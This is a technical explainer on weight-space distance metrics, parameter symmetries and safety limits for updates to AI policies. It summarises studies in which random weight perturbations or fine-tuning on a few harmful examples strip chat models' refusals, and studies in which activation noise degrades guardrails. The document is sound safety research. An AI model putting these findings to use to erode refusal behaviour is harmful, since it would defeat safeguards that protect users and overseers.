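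Another measure is the highest loss inside a Euclidean ball around the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length equals the ball's radius, so that the ball contains a network whose first layer is zero and whose output doesn't depend on the input. With the weights (0.1, 10), which again give 0.731, a ball of radius 0.1 reaches (0, 10), where the policy picks either action with probability 0.5. A Euclidean limit around a safe policy has the same weakness, because a limit of 0.1 may allow only small changes in behaviour or may allow a policy whose output doesn't depend on its input, depending on how the layers are scaled.

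A third measure, the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, is infinite for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, so it cannot rank these minima. However, Dinh and colleagues found no similar way to manipulate another measure, the highest loss within a random subspace, for ReLU networks.

Adaptive sharpness (2021) corrects for rescaling by dividing each weight's perturbation by that weight's size, but it gave inconsistent results on transformers. In *Hide & Seek* (2025), da Silva, Dangel and Oore suspect this is because attention layers have many symmetries besides rescaling. They measure sharpness on a quotient space, where all equivalent weights count as a single point, and let perturbations follow the shortest curved paths there. On large vision and language transformers, their measure correlated more strongly with generalisation than any earlier measure they knew of.

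*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) supplies theory for the same idea. If stochastic gradient descent is stable near a solution that fits its training data exactly, then the flatness measure on the quotient is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. Under further assumptions, this result also bounds the error on new data. Miyagawa tested the first bound on a network with ten hidden neurons and 25 training examples, and it held for all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size. This experiment is a sanity check on the theorem and provides little evidence about large models.

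Requiring invariance to the symmetries rules out some metrics but does not determine which of the rest to use. Miyagawa's construction begins by fixing some metric on the quotient space. For the two-weight policy with w₁ > 0, the quotient is the logit z, and one could measure either the relative change in z or the squared Fisher size of the change, p(1 − p)(Δz)². Neither depends on how z is split between w₁ and w₂. Changes in z from 1 to 1.1 and from 10 to 11 are equal in relative terms, but the squared Fisher size of the second is about 43 times smaller, because the policy is already almost deterministic at z = 10.

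### The symmetries of real networks

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the known symmetries. A large network has the symmetries of its parts, so one can work through an architecture component by component.

**Rescaling single neurons.** In a ReLU network, one can multiply each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by its own positive α and divide its outgoing weights by the same α without changing the network's output. The symmetry depends on the activation function. For a tanh neuron, the only possible α other than 1 is −1. The feed-forward layers in Llama models multiply a gated branch by a linear branch, and the rescaling applies between the linear branch's weights and the outgoing weights.

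Layer-normalised distance passed the first test above only because each layer had a single weight. If a layer has two neurons whose incoming weights each have length 1, scaling one neuron by 10 raises the layer's squared length from 2 to 101. An unchanged update to the other neuron then contributes about 50 times less to the squared distance. Normalising each neuron separately would solve this, at least for the incoming weights.

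**Reordering hidden units.** Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. All of the metrics pass the first test, since the same terms appear in a different order, but Euclidean distance fails the second. Suppose the logit is the weighted sum of two hidden units, one with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and the other with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight −1. Swapping them gives a network that behaves identically but is √10 ≈ 3.16 away in Euclidean distance.

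**Scaling before a normalisation layer.** Batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation over a batch, so any positive factor on the weights producing that feature cancels. Layer normalisation divides all the features of one input by a single standard deviation, so only a factor common to the whole matrix cancels. A small constant in the denominator makes both cancellations slightly inexact. Doubling such a matrix changes it by a Euclidean distance equal to its norm and a layer-normalised distance of 1. The Fisher distance is exactly zero, unlike that between A and B, because the equivalent weights lie on a straight line.

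**Shifting the inputs to a softmax.** Softmax turns a list of logits into probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change those probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix that produces the logits therefore leaves the policy unchanged. If both the reference and the updated matrix are shifted this way, the shift cancels in their difference, so Euclidean distance passes the first test. Layer-normalised distance fails because it divides by the length of a matrix, and the shift changes that length.

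**Invertible maps in attention.** An attention head compares tokens using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the comparison depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W_Q by W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K by W_K gᵀ leaves the product unchanged. The value and output matrices can be transformed in a similar way, and reordering whole heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged. Adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling but not to a general g, because g can mix coordinates as well as stretch them.

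Mixing coordinates also changes distances under metrics that use v. Suppose the Fisher matrix for two weights has diagonal entries 1 and 0, so that a unit move in the second weight has a squared size of zero. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes both diagonal entries ½. The same move now has a squared size of ½ if we use only the diagonal, but the full matrix still gives zero because the rotation also changes its off-diagonal entries.

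Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, or about 1%. A common layout at this size has 12 layers of 12 heads with a head width of 64. The two invertible maps per head then give 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648 redundant dimensions, which matches their count.

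Newer models have fewer of these symmetries. Llama and Qwen use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on a token's position. An allowed g must commute with these rotations, which typically limits it to scaling and rotating each pair separately. With rotary embeddings, the layout above would have 64 symmetry dimensions per head for queries and keys instead of 4,096, and 599,040 symmetry dimensions in total. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, also find that rotary embeddings shrink the symmetry group considerably, whereas the older sinusoidal encodings leave it intact.

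**The factors of a low-rank adapter.** A low-rank adapter changes the weights by ΔW = PQ, where we use P and Q because A and B already name the two policies. For any invertible R, the factors PR⁻¹ and RQ give the same ΔW. Yen, Si and colleagues (*LoRA Done RITE*, 2024) ask whether an optimiser makes the same change to ΔW whichever factors it starts from. They multiply one factor by s and divide the other by s. Under plain gradient descent, this multiplies the two first-order contributions to the change in ΔW by 1/s² and s². Under Adam without momentum, it multiplies them by 1/s and s, so with both optimisers the change in ΔW depends on the starting factors.

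The two-weight policy behaves the same way. A small gradient step that changes the logit by 2 units from A changes it by about 100 from B. For an Adam step, the changes are 2 and 10.1. This is a practical problem for adapters from the first step, because one factor usually starts at zero and the other at random values.

Yen and colleagues argue that no diagonal scaling can be invariant under every R, and they note that Shampoo, which uses full matrices, fails as well. Their own optimiser is invariant, and with a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model it reached 55.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 48.4% for Adam. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, since the two optimisers differ in other respects, and it measured accuracy, not safety. *AltLoRA* (2025) points to a method that lost invariance by combining a scaled form of gradient descent with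 Adam's element-wise scaling, and proposes projections that preserve invariance when the optimiser uses momentum.

Measuring an adapter is simpler than training one, provided that one multiplies the factors first.

#### Is the list complete?

For tanh networks, under known conditions, reordering and sign flips account for all the redundancy. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, as Zhao and colleagues explain. In the two-weight policy, for example, the probability is 0.5 whenever w₁ is negative, whatever the value of w₂, but no rescaling turns (−1, 5) into (−3, −200). Wang and Wang prove that their list is complete for standard attention if the matrices have full rank and a further condition on the heads holds. The existence and number of symmetries in neural networks in general are still open questions, according to *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026).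 So a metric could pass every test in this catalogue and still respond to some redundancy that nobody has described.

### Short updates and separately trained models

Symmetries matter least when a developer compares short updates that all start from the same reference weights. The comparison then involves only one representation of the reference policy. The loss is also constant along a symmetry, so the gradient has no component in that direction and training tends not to move that way. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) confirmed this on a small attention model. The share of the gradient that lay along the shared rotations of queries and keys was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for a random pair of matrices.

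This reassurance covers the gradient, which an optimiser may not follow. At B the gradient is proportional to (0.1, 10), perpendicular to the symmetry direction (10, −0.1). Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so 49% of its squared length lies along the symmetry direction. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proves for shallow networks that only the part of a step perpendicular to the symmetry direction changes the function to first order. Weight decay at B points almost entirely along the symmetry direction. A long run with Adam and weight decay can therefore accumulate Euclidean distance that is largely unrelated to changes in behaviour.

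Even for short updates, a numerical limit applies only to one set of reference weights. A Euclidean limit of 0.1 lets the probability rise to at most 0.759 from A, but to 0.881 from B. A developer who tunes a limit on one model and reuses it on the next release is assuming that the two have similar internal scales. Reusing a limit after software has folded a normalisation layer's gains into the next matrix relies on the same assumption, since folding changes the weights but not the policy.

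Raw distance between separately trained models is close to meaningless, because the two runs may order and scale their units differently. For the same reason, merging two versions of one safe policy by averaging their weights can produce an unsafe policy. The average of A and B takes action 1 with probability 0.954, although both originals take it with probability 0.731. Averaging the two reordered networks from the catalogue gives two hidden units with outgoing weights of zero, so with an input of 1 the merged policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.5, while both originals choose it with probability 0.269.

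The usual remedy is to reorder and rescale one model to match the other before measuring or averaging. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which removing reordering and scaling symmetries made the loss more likely to stay low on the straight line between two trained networks. Tran and colleagues used an alignment algorithm on transformers and found such low-loss lines in some settings but not others, depending heavily on the position encoding. Alignment is therefore worth trying, but the merged model needs its own safety tests. The problem is milder for models retrained from a common reference, because they start with the same ordering and scales.

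### Results by metric and symmetry

The table gives the result of the first test, with v and the Fisher matrix recomputed after the transformation.

| Symmetry | Euclidean | Layer-normalised | √v | v | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling single ReLU neurons by α | Fails: squared changes grow by α² | Fails: one neuron alters the divisor for its whole layer | Fails: a factor of α remains | Passes: v shrinks by α² and cancels the growth | Passes: slopes shrink as changes grow |
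| Reordering hidden units | Passes: same terms in a new order | Passes: layer lengths stay the same | Passes: each v moves with its weight | Passes: each v moves with its weight | Passes: rows and columns move together |
| Scaling by c before normalisation | Fails: squared changes grow by c² | Passes for one common factor, which the divisor shares; fails for separate factors per feature | Fails: a factor of c remains | Passes: v shrinks by c² | Passes: slopes shrink by c |
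| Shifting softmax inputs | Passes: the shift cancels in the difference | Fails: the shift changes the divisor | Passes: slopes stay the same | Passes: slopes stay the same | Passes: slopes stay the same |
| Invertible query–key maps | Fails except for rotations, which preserve length | Fails except for rotations and overall scaling, which the divisor absorbs | Fails except for reordering and sign flips, since stretching leaves a factor | Fails if the map mixes coordinates, since v has no off-diagonal entries | Passes: the full matrix has those entries |
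| Adapter factors, measured separately | Fails except for rotations, as for queries and keys | Undefined at the usual start, where one factor is zero | Fails, as for queries and keys | Fails if the map mixes coordinates | Passes: the full matrix transforms with the factors |

The Fisher column holds only for the exact Fisher matrix. Damping adds a multiple of the identity to that matrix, which reintroduces some of the Euclidean metric's failures. Damping is used because the undamped matrix gives zero size to some nonzero updates, including those along attention's symmetry directions, as *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* notes.

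In the second test, no metric in the table gives zero for every pair of equivalent networks. Fisher distance gives zero where the equivalent weights lie on a straight line, as they do with normalisation and softmax shifts. Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units generally have a distance above zero under all five metrics.

To run the first test on a real network:

1. Save the reference weights and the updated weights in 64-bit precision.
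2. Apply one symmetry to both. For a ReLU neuron, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 8 and divide the outgoing weights by 8. A power of two avoids rounding errors.
3. Compare the outputs before and after, input by input, on data that played no part in choosing the transformation. Zhao and colleagues describe transformations that preserve outputs on one batch only, and others that preserve only an average.
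4. Recompute any gradient statistics at the transformed weights with the same data and random seed. Adam's stored v describes the old weights.
5. Divide the new squared size of the update by the old one. The ratio should be 1.

A useful control is a transformation that should change the outputs, such as multiplying the incoming weights without dividing the outgoing ones. Wang and Wang did this with GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, while invalid ones caused large errors. If the outputs in step 3 don't change under the invalid transformation either, the inputs probably never activate that neuron.

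This Python script runs the size comparison for the two-weight policy:

```python
import numpy as np

def squared_sizes(w, u):              # valid while w[0] > 0
    p = 1 / (1 + np.exp(-w[0] * w[1]))
    slopes = np.array([w[1], w[0]])
    F = p * (1 - p) * np.outer(slopes, slopes)
    v = np.diag(F)
    return {"Euclidean": u @ u,
            "layer-normalised": np.sum((u / w) ** 2),
            "sqrt(v)": np.sqrt(v) @ u**2,
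            "v": v @ u**2,
            "Fisher": u @ F @ u}

T = np.diag([10, 0.1])                # the symmetry that turns A into B
w, u = np.array([1.0, 1.0]), np.array([0.0, 0.1])
old, new = squared_sizes(w, u), squared_sizes(T @ w, T @ u)
for name in old:
    print(name, new[name] / old[name])
```

Apart from rounding, the code prints 0.01 for Euclidean distance, 0.1 for √v and 1 for the other three. Replacing `T @ u` with `u` in the second call adds 0.1 to w₂ at both points and changes the ratios to 1, 10 and 100 respectively.

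## Computing Euclidean and layer-normalised distance

Euclidean and layer-normalised distance need only the two sets of weights, so an outside auditor with the same files will get the same answer as the developer.

### Euclidean distance in practice

1. Merge any adapters into the matrices they modify. If software has folded or reordered weights in only one of the two files, undo that first.
2. Convert both files to 64-bit numbers.
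3. Subtract tensor by tensor, square the differences and add them up. Count a shared matrix once, since many language models use the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. Leave out stored constants that training doesn't change.
4. Take the square root of the total, and keep the subtotal for each tensor.

The second step guards against rounding errors. Developers often store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. A running total in this format stops growing once it is 256 times as large as the next term, which is a problem when there are eight billion terms.

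Low precision also affects training. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this rounding was why reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few weights. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse. The distance between two bfloat16 files is correct for those files, but it can miss changes in a higher-precision copy from which training will continue.

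A Euclidean distance of zero means that the weights are identical, and therefore the policy too, so an auditor can confirm that frozen layers did not change by checking that their subtotals are zero. Euclidean distance, unlike KL divergence, also obeys the triangle inequality. If each of three successive releases is within 5 of the one before it, starting from the reference policy, the last is within 15 of the reference.

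Euclidean distance is enough for comparing checkpoints from one training run, or for catching a large change in a process that should barely touch the weights, such as a file conversion. It is also enough when someone has proved that every policy within a given radius is safe. Otherwise the distance is hard to interpret. For example, if eight billion weights have a typical size of 0.02, the weight vector has a length of about 1,789, but you would need experiments to tell whether a move of 10 is dangerous.

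### How far can an aligned model move before it stops refusing?

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. They drew a Gaussian direction for each layer, scaled it to the layer's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and multiplied it by a factor α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.25, each layer changes by 25% of its norm. They then gave the models 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted the refusals with a keyword search.

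Refusals held steady around α = 0 and then dropped almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions changed more gradually. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than for the 7-billion-weight version.

In the sample answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model began a fluent tutorial on computer viruses at α = −0.25 but still refused at α = +0.25. No matrix metric can reflect this difference, because uᵀGu is the same for u and −u. At ±0.5 the model produced gibberish, which a keyword search counts as a failure to refuse. This miscounting doesn't account for the basin, since the text stayed fluent up to about |α| = 0.4 and a separate safety classifier found a similar shape.

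The size of the basin also depends on the system prompt. Peng and colleagues summarise it in a score called VISAGE, which is roughly the average percentage of harmful requests that the model does not answer, over random perturbations up to |α| = 0.5. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74.1 with the default system prompt and 20.8 without one. A radius measured with one system prompt may therefore be much too large for a deployment that uses another.

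The VISAGE paper proposes its score as a measure of the risk from later fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak. Only two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, were fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. The attack success rate on the 80 requests then rose to 90% for Llama, which had the higher score, and 95% for Vicuna, a difference of four requests. The paper also reports Vicuna's score inconsistently, as 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another.

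#### Random noise and training

Training on those ten examples damaged the model while moving its weights only a short distance. Five passes through ten examples take at most 50 steps. At an assumed learning rate of 0.00002, Adam would move each weight by roughly 0.001 at most, or 5% of a typical weight of 0.02. The random change that made Llama-2-7B-chat comply at α = −0.25 moved the weights at least five times as far.

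Random noise is a weak test because an update along a sensitive direction can do far more damage than a random one of the same length, as the calculation by Springer and colleagues implies. They add that harmless fine-tuning can start out almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, and that the curvature of the loss then bends its path towards them. Checking the direction of the first few steps is therefore not enough.

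*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the random-noise test on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after fine-tuning with four methods. Its own method has the highest VISAGE score, 56.1. The score averages over random directions, so it is evidence of tolerance to noise. Tolerance to further training has to be tested separately.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined an alignment direction as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned counterpart. They found that the model stayed safe over a much longer range in this direction than in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a Euclidean penalty on the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the rate of unsafe answers was 4.0%, compared with 17.6% for ordinary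 fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task was 84.3% with both methods.

It is less clear that the method works because of the alignment direction. The cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction averaged 0.00063. If that direction is a single vector, as the paper's formula suggests, only about 0.00004% of a harmful update's squared length lies along it. In that case, the penalty applies to practically the whole update and is almost the same as an ordinary Euclidean penalty. The baselines include Lisa, which has a proximity constraint, but not a Euclidean penalty by itself.

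Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to the alignment direction, but their comparison with random directions doesn't support this. Their random directions gave a cosine of 0.0085, larger than that of the harmful updates. A truly random direction in a space of almost seven billion dimensions would give about 0.00001, so their baseline must have been more restricted.

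Freezing the weights linked to safety also failed to preserve it in two earlier studies cited by *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). Safety can fail even when the weight distance is zero. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to models' activations (the intermediate values computed for each input), and harmful outputs rose by up to 27%.

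#### Do weight distances predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then retrained it on the digits alone and recorded how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. They compared how well several measures of the network's change accounted for this forgetting. The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the spectral norm of the change (the most it can stretch any input vector) explained 58%. KL divergence on the new task, the digits, explained 96%.

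KL divergence does less well on language models. Shenfeld and colleagues' fit on these models explained 71% of the variation, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to 27% for a straight-line fit. Neither figure shows that weight distances do better there, but the 96% is probably a poor guide to how much KL divergence outperforms them.

### Measuring relative change within a layer

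The simplest layer-normalised measure is the Frobenius ratio, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, where W is a layer's reference matrix and ΔW is the change from it. Peng and colleagues' α is a ratio of this kind. There are two common alternatives.

A per-row ratio divides the change in each row by that row's own length. In a layer that multiplies its input by W, each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. In a convolutional layer, each flattened filter counts as a row. Per-row ratios can reveal changes that barely affect the ratio for a large matrix. Suppose an embedding matrix has 128,256 rows of equal length, one for each token. If an update changes only a rare token's row, by 100% of its length, the Frobenius ratio for the matrix is just 0.28%. A developer worried that a rare word might trigger unsafe behaviour should therefore look at the largest per-row ratio.

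A spectral ratio divides the spectral norm of ΔW by that of W. A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors called singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-one change has only one nonzero singular value, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal. If a change with the same Frobenius norm is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each singular value is smaller by a factor of √4096 = 64. The rank-one change can therefore alter the layer's output for a given input by up to 64 times as much.

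The next table lists four changes to such a matrix, all with a Frobenius ratio of 1%. The values are for a W with independent random entries of typical size 0.02, which has a Frobenius norm of 82 and a spectral norm of about 2.6.

| Change to W | Spectral norm of the change | Spectral ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all directions | 0.013 | 0.5% |
| Independent random noise | 0.026 | 1% |
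| Rank 8, spread evenly over eight directions | 0.29 | 11% |
| Rank one | 0.82 | 32% |

Trained matrices often have a few large singular values, which would lower all four spectral ratios by the same factor.

Training tends to produce concentrated updates. A layer's gradient on one input vector is the outer product of that vector and an error signal, so it has rank one and acts most strongly on inputs similar to the one that produced it. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* that the spectral norm is therefore a fairly tight estimate of how much a gradient update changes a layer's output. A rank-8 adapter update has a Frobenius norm at most √8 ≈ 2.8 times its spectral norm, so it cannot be spread over as many directions as noise.

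This may explain part of the gap between noise and fine-tuning. Under the table's assumptions, random noise with a Frobenius ratio of 25% also has a spectral ratio of 25%, whereas a rank-one update reaches the same spectral ratio with a Frobenius ratio of 0.8%.

Width matters for the same reason. When the matrix entries have the same typical size, a rank-one change with a Frobenius ratio of 1% has a spectral ratio of 16% in a 1024 by 1024 matrix and 64% in a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix. A Frobenius limit tuned on a small model is therefore too loose for a wider one.

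The spectral norm counts only the largest singular value, so a change that stretches 100 directions by 0.1 has the same spectral norm as one that stretches a single direction by 0.1. It also measures the effect on the worst possible input, although the policy may never encounter anything similar.

This script computes all three ratios, along with Euclidean distance, from two dictionaries of PyTorch weights:

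```python
import torch

def spectral(M, steps=100):
    x = torch.randn(M.shape[1], dtype=M.dtype)
    for _ in range(steps):
        x = M.T @ (M @ x)
        x = x / x.norm()
    return (M @ x).norm()

def compare(old, new):          # merge adapters first
    total = 0.0
    for name, W in old.items():
        W = W.double()
        D = new[name].double() - W
        total += D.square().sum().item()
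        if W.dim() == 2 and D.any():
            print(name,
                  (D.norm() / W.norm()).item(),
                  (D.norm(dim=1) / W.norm(dim=1)).max().item(),
                  (spectral(D) / spectral(W)).item())
    print("Euclidean distance:", total ** 0.5)
```

The function `spectral` uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes a change look smaller than it is. Large and colleagues use only two iterations per training step, but they reuse the vector from the previous step. For a single measurement against a safety limit, it is worth doubling the number of iterations to check that the result doesn't change.

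### Combining the layers

Small relative changes in successive layers can multiply. Suppose a network computes a·b·x, where a and b are single weights. If both weights grow by 1%, the output grows by a factor of 1.01 × 1.01, or 2.01%. Bernstein and colleagues extend this to L layers in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*. If layer l has a relative change of rₗ, the relative change in the output can be as large as

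(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) ⋯ (1 + r_L) − 1.

For a 1% change in each of 32 layers, this is 1.01³² − 1, or about 37%.

The 37% is an idealisation because it leaves out a factor in the paper's theorem. For plain networks of matrices and activation functions, the theorem's bound is the expression above multiplied by ((β/α)κ²)ᴸ. Here α and β are the least and most that the activation function can scale its input, and κ bounds the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in each matrix. Even if α = β and κ is only 2, the extra factor for 32 layers is 4³², about 2 × 10¹⁹, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Bernstein and colleagues set this factor to one and apply the resulting product to the loss gradient as a modelling assumption, which they call deep relative trust.

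Using spectral ratios avoids the extra factor. If the network has no biases and its activation function never increases the distance between two inputs, as with ReLU, the product formula is a valid bound. The 37% is then relative to the largest output that the layers' spectral norms allow for that input. The actual output may be far smaller, so its relative change may be far greater than 37%.

In experiments with handwritten digits, Bernstein and colleagues moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount. The loss and gradient of a 16-layer network grew almost exponentially with the size of the change, while those of a two-layer network grew much more mildly. Bernstein and colleagues left open how skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, would affect this growth.

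Transformers have skip connections, which can weaken the compounding considerably. Suppose each of 32 blocks adds 1/32 of its input to that input, multiplying it by 1 + 1/32. Raising each block's contribution by 1% changes the factor to 1 + 1.01/32, and the final output rises by only about 1%. A real transformer's blocks do much more than rescale their input, so neither 1% nor 37% is a safe assumption.

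The rule for combining layers can change which of two updates counts as larger:

| Rule | 1% change in each of 32 layers | 10% change in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1% | 10% |
| Root of the sum of squares | 5.7% | 10% |
| Sum | 32% | 10% |
| Product formula | 37% | 10% |

The maximum is the easiest limit to enforce on a deployed policy, since each layer has its own cap. The product formula gives a way to choose that cap. To keep the total change within 10% over 32 layers, each layer may change by at most 1.1^(1/32) − 1, or about 0.3%. The product formula is also the natural choice for a deep network without skip connections, and the sum is close to it when the changes are small. The root of the sum of squares is the only one of the four with the matrix form uᵀGu (when the ratios are Frobenius ratios), so it suits methods that require a matrix.

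*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that, in steepest descent, the rule changes only the length of each layer's step. The direction within each layer depends on that layer's own norm.

None of these rules captures how layers interact in producing refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts, block by block. The feed-forward layers accounted for most of the refusal behaviour and the attention layers for much less. Copying more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals, which cannot happen if each block adds its own contribution. By all four rules, copying another block would still move the model closer to the aligned one.

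### From LARS to the modular norm

Relative change became popular as a way to train with large batches. LARS (2017) gives every layer its own learning rate, so that each step changes the layer by a fixed fraction η of its norm:

ΔWₗ = −η (‖Wₗ‖ / ‖gₗ‖) gₗ,

where gₗ is the layer's gradient. LAMB (2020) applies similar scaling to Adam's steps. Bernstein and colleagues derived almost the same rule as LARS from deep relative trust and named it Fromage. It trained plain networks at least 50 layers deep, whereas standard optimisers failed beyond 25. The same η = 0.01 worked on all four of their larger benchmarks. On the transformer benchmark, however, Adam reached a training perplexity of 36.8, much better than Fromage's 66.1 (lower is better).

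Large and colleagues objected that a Frobenius norm scales badly with width, and that deep relative trust applied only to plain networks. Their modular norm gives each layer a norm suited to its type and takes a weighted maximum over the layers. For a linear layer, the norm is the spectral norm multiplied by √(number of inputs / number of outputs), which measures the largest possible change in the output's root-mean-square size. When part 1 of a network feeds into part 2, the combined size of changes w₁ and w₂ is

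max( s₂ · (m/m₁) · ‖w₁‖, (m/m₂) · ‖w₂‖ ), with m = m₁ + m₂.

The sensitivity s₂ measures how strongly part 2 can amplify a change in its input. The user chooses the masses m₁ and m₂, which set how much each part may contribute to learning.

With equal masses, changes of 0.01 and 0.02, and s₂ = 1, the modular norm is max(0.02, 0.04) = 0.04. If part 2 can triple a change in its input, then s₂ = 3 and the norm is max(0.06, 0.04) = 0.06. Under certain conditions, the modular norm bounds the change in the network's output to first order. That would make it attractive as a safety limit, because it depends on where a layer sits in the network and can be computed without data.

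For a linear layer, the bound holds only if the spectral norm of the weights stays within a limit. Large and colleagues met this condition at the start of training but did not enforce it afterwards. A developer applying the formula to an existing model must therefore check the spectral norms first, or replace the assumed sensitivities with measured ones.

Newhouse (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced such limits throughout training. A Lipschitz bound of 10 means that the output changes by at most 10 times as much as the input. A transformer with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, and a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% on Shakespeare's text. Developers can therefore build models that keep the guarantee, but these two are far smaller than the chat models in the perturbation studies.

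By 2026, this line of work had mainly influenced optimisers. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces it from early experiments with spectral norms to Muon, which developers have scaled up to large language models. The best norm for each type of layer is still unsettled. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) offers gradient noise as a possible explanation for why embedding and output layers train better with a norm that measures the largest change to any single weight. These arguments concern efficient training, and a norm that trains a layer well may not be the one that best predicts lost refusals.

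### When relative change misleads

If a layer's weights all start at zero, the ratio divides by zero and gives infinite or undefined values. If they start close to zero, it gives enormous ones. Embedding rows for unused tokens can cause the same problem in the per-row ratio. Setting a minimum value for the denominator keeps the result finite, but for layers whose starting norm is below that minimum, the measure is just a rescaled Euclidean distance, so one should record which layers are affected.

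If an adapter's factors are measured separately, a factor that started at zero has an infinite layer-normalised distance, even if the adapter has barely changed the model's output. Merging the adapter into the full weight matrix first avoids this, because the change is then divided by the size of that matrix.

**Biases.** A bias vector with 4,096 entries of 0.001 has a length of 0.064. Adding another 0.001 to each entry is a 100% change, but this change hardly matters if the layer adds the biases to values that are typically around 1. If a few bias vectors dominate the total, one can append each bias to its weight matrix as an extra column and compute a single ratio for both.

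**Normalisation gains** multiply a layer's normalised inputs, so raising them all by 1% has the same effect as raising the next matrix by 1%. If an update raises the gains by 1% and lowers the matrix by 1%, the two changes almost cancel, but a layer-normalised distance counts both. Folding the gains into the next matrix in both files removes the double counting.

When normalisation cancels a layer's scale, the gradient is perpendicular to the layer's weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a LARS step of relative size η without weight decay therefore multiplies the squared norm of the weights by 1 + η². At η = 0.01, the weights are about 1.65 times as long after 10,000 steps, even though their length has no effect on the policy. Bernstein and colleagues observed that this growth caused numerical overflow. Fromage corrects it by dividing the updated weights by √(1 + η²).

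Drift in a layer's norm makes the distance too small or too large, depending on which norm is the denominator. Dividing by the current norm makes a change of fixed length count for 39% less after those 10,000 steps. Dividing by the reference norm counts the growth itself as distance from the reference policy. A sign of this problem is a layer whose norm keeps rising while the policy's outputs on a fixed set of prompts barely change. If normalisation cancels the scale of the whole matrix, one can rescale the new matrix to the reference norm before subtracting.

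## Using the optimiser's own statistics as a metric

Training with Adam produces one number per weight that records how large that weight's gradients have been. A developer who kept these numbers can turn them into a weighted distance with very little extra computation. However, the numbers depend on the training objective, which may have little to do with safety.

### What Adam stores

At each step, Adam computes the gradient g of the average loss over a mini-batch (a small random sample of the training data). It then updates two running averages for every weight:

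mᵢ ← β₁mᵢ + (1 − β₁)gᵢ

vᵢ ← β₂vᵢ + (1 − β₂)gᵢ²

The weight changes by −ηmᵢ/(√vᵢ + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides vᵢ by 1 − β₂ᵗ after t steps and corrects mᵢ in the same way.

PyTorch saves v without this correction, under the name `exp_avg_sq`. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the saved values after 50 steps are about 20 times too small. For a model with eight billion weights, v takes up 32 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

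### Scaling by √v or by v

Adam's step corresponds to a distance that multiplies the squared change in weight i by √vᵢ, as the derivation of gradient descent showed. A Fisher-like distance uses vᵢ itself, because vᵢ and the diagonal of the Fisher matrix are both averages of squared gradients. The two distances can rank updates differently, although people often treat them as interchangeable.

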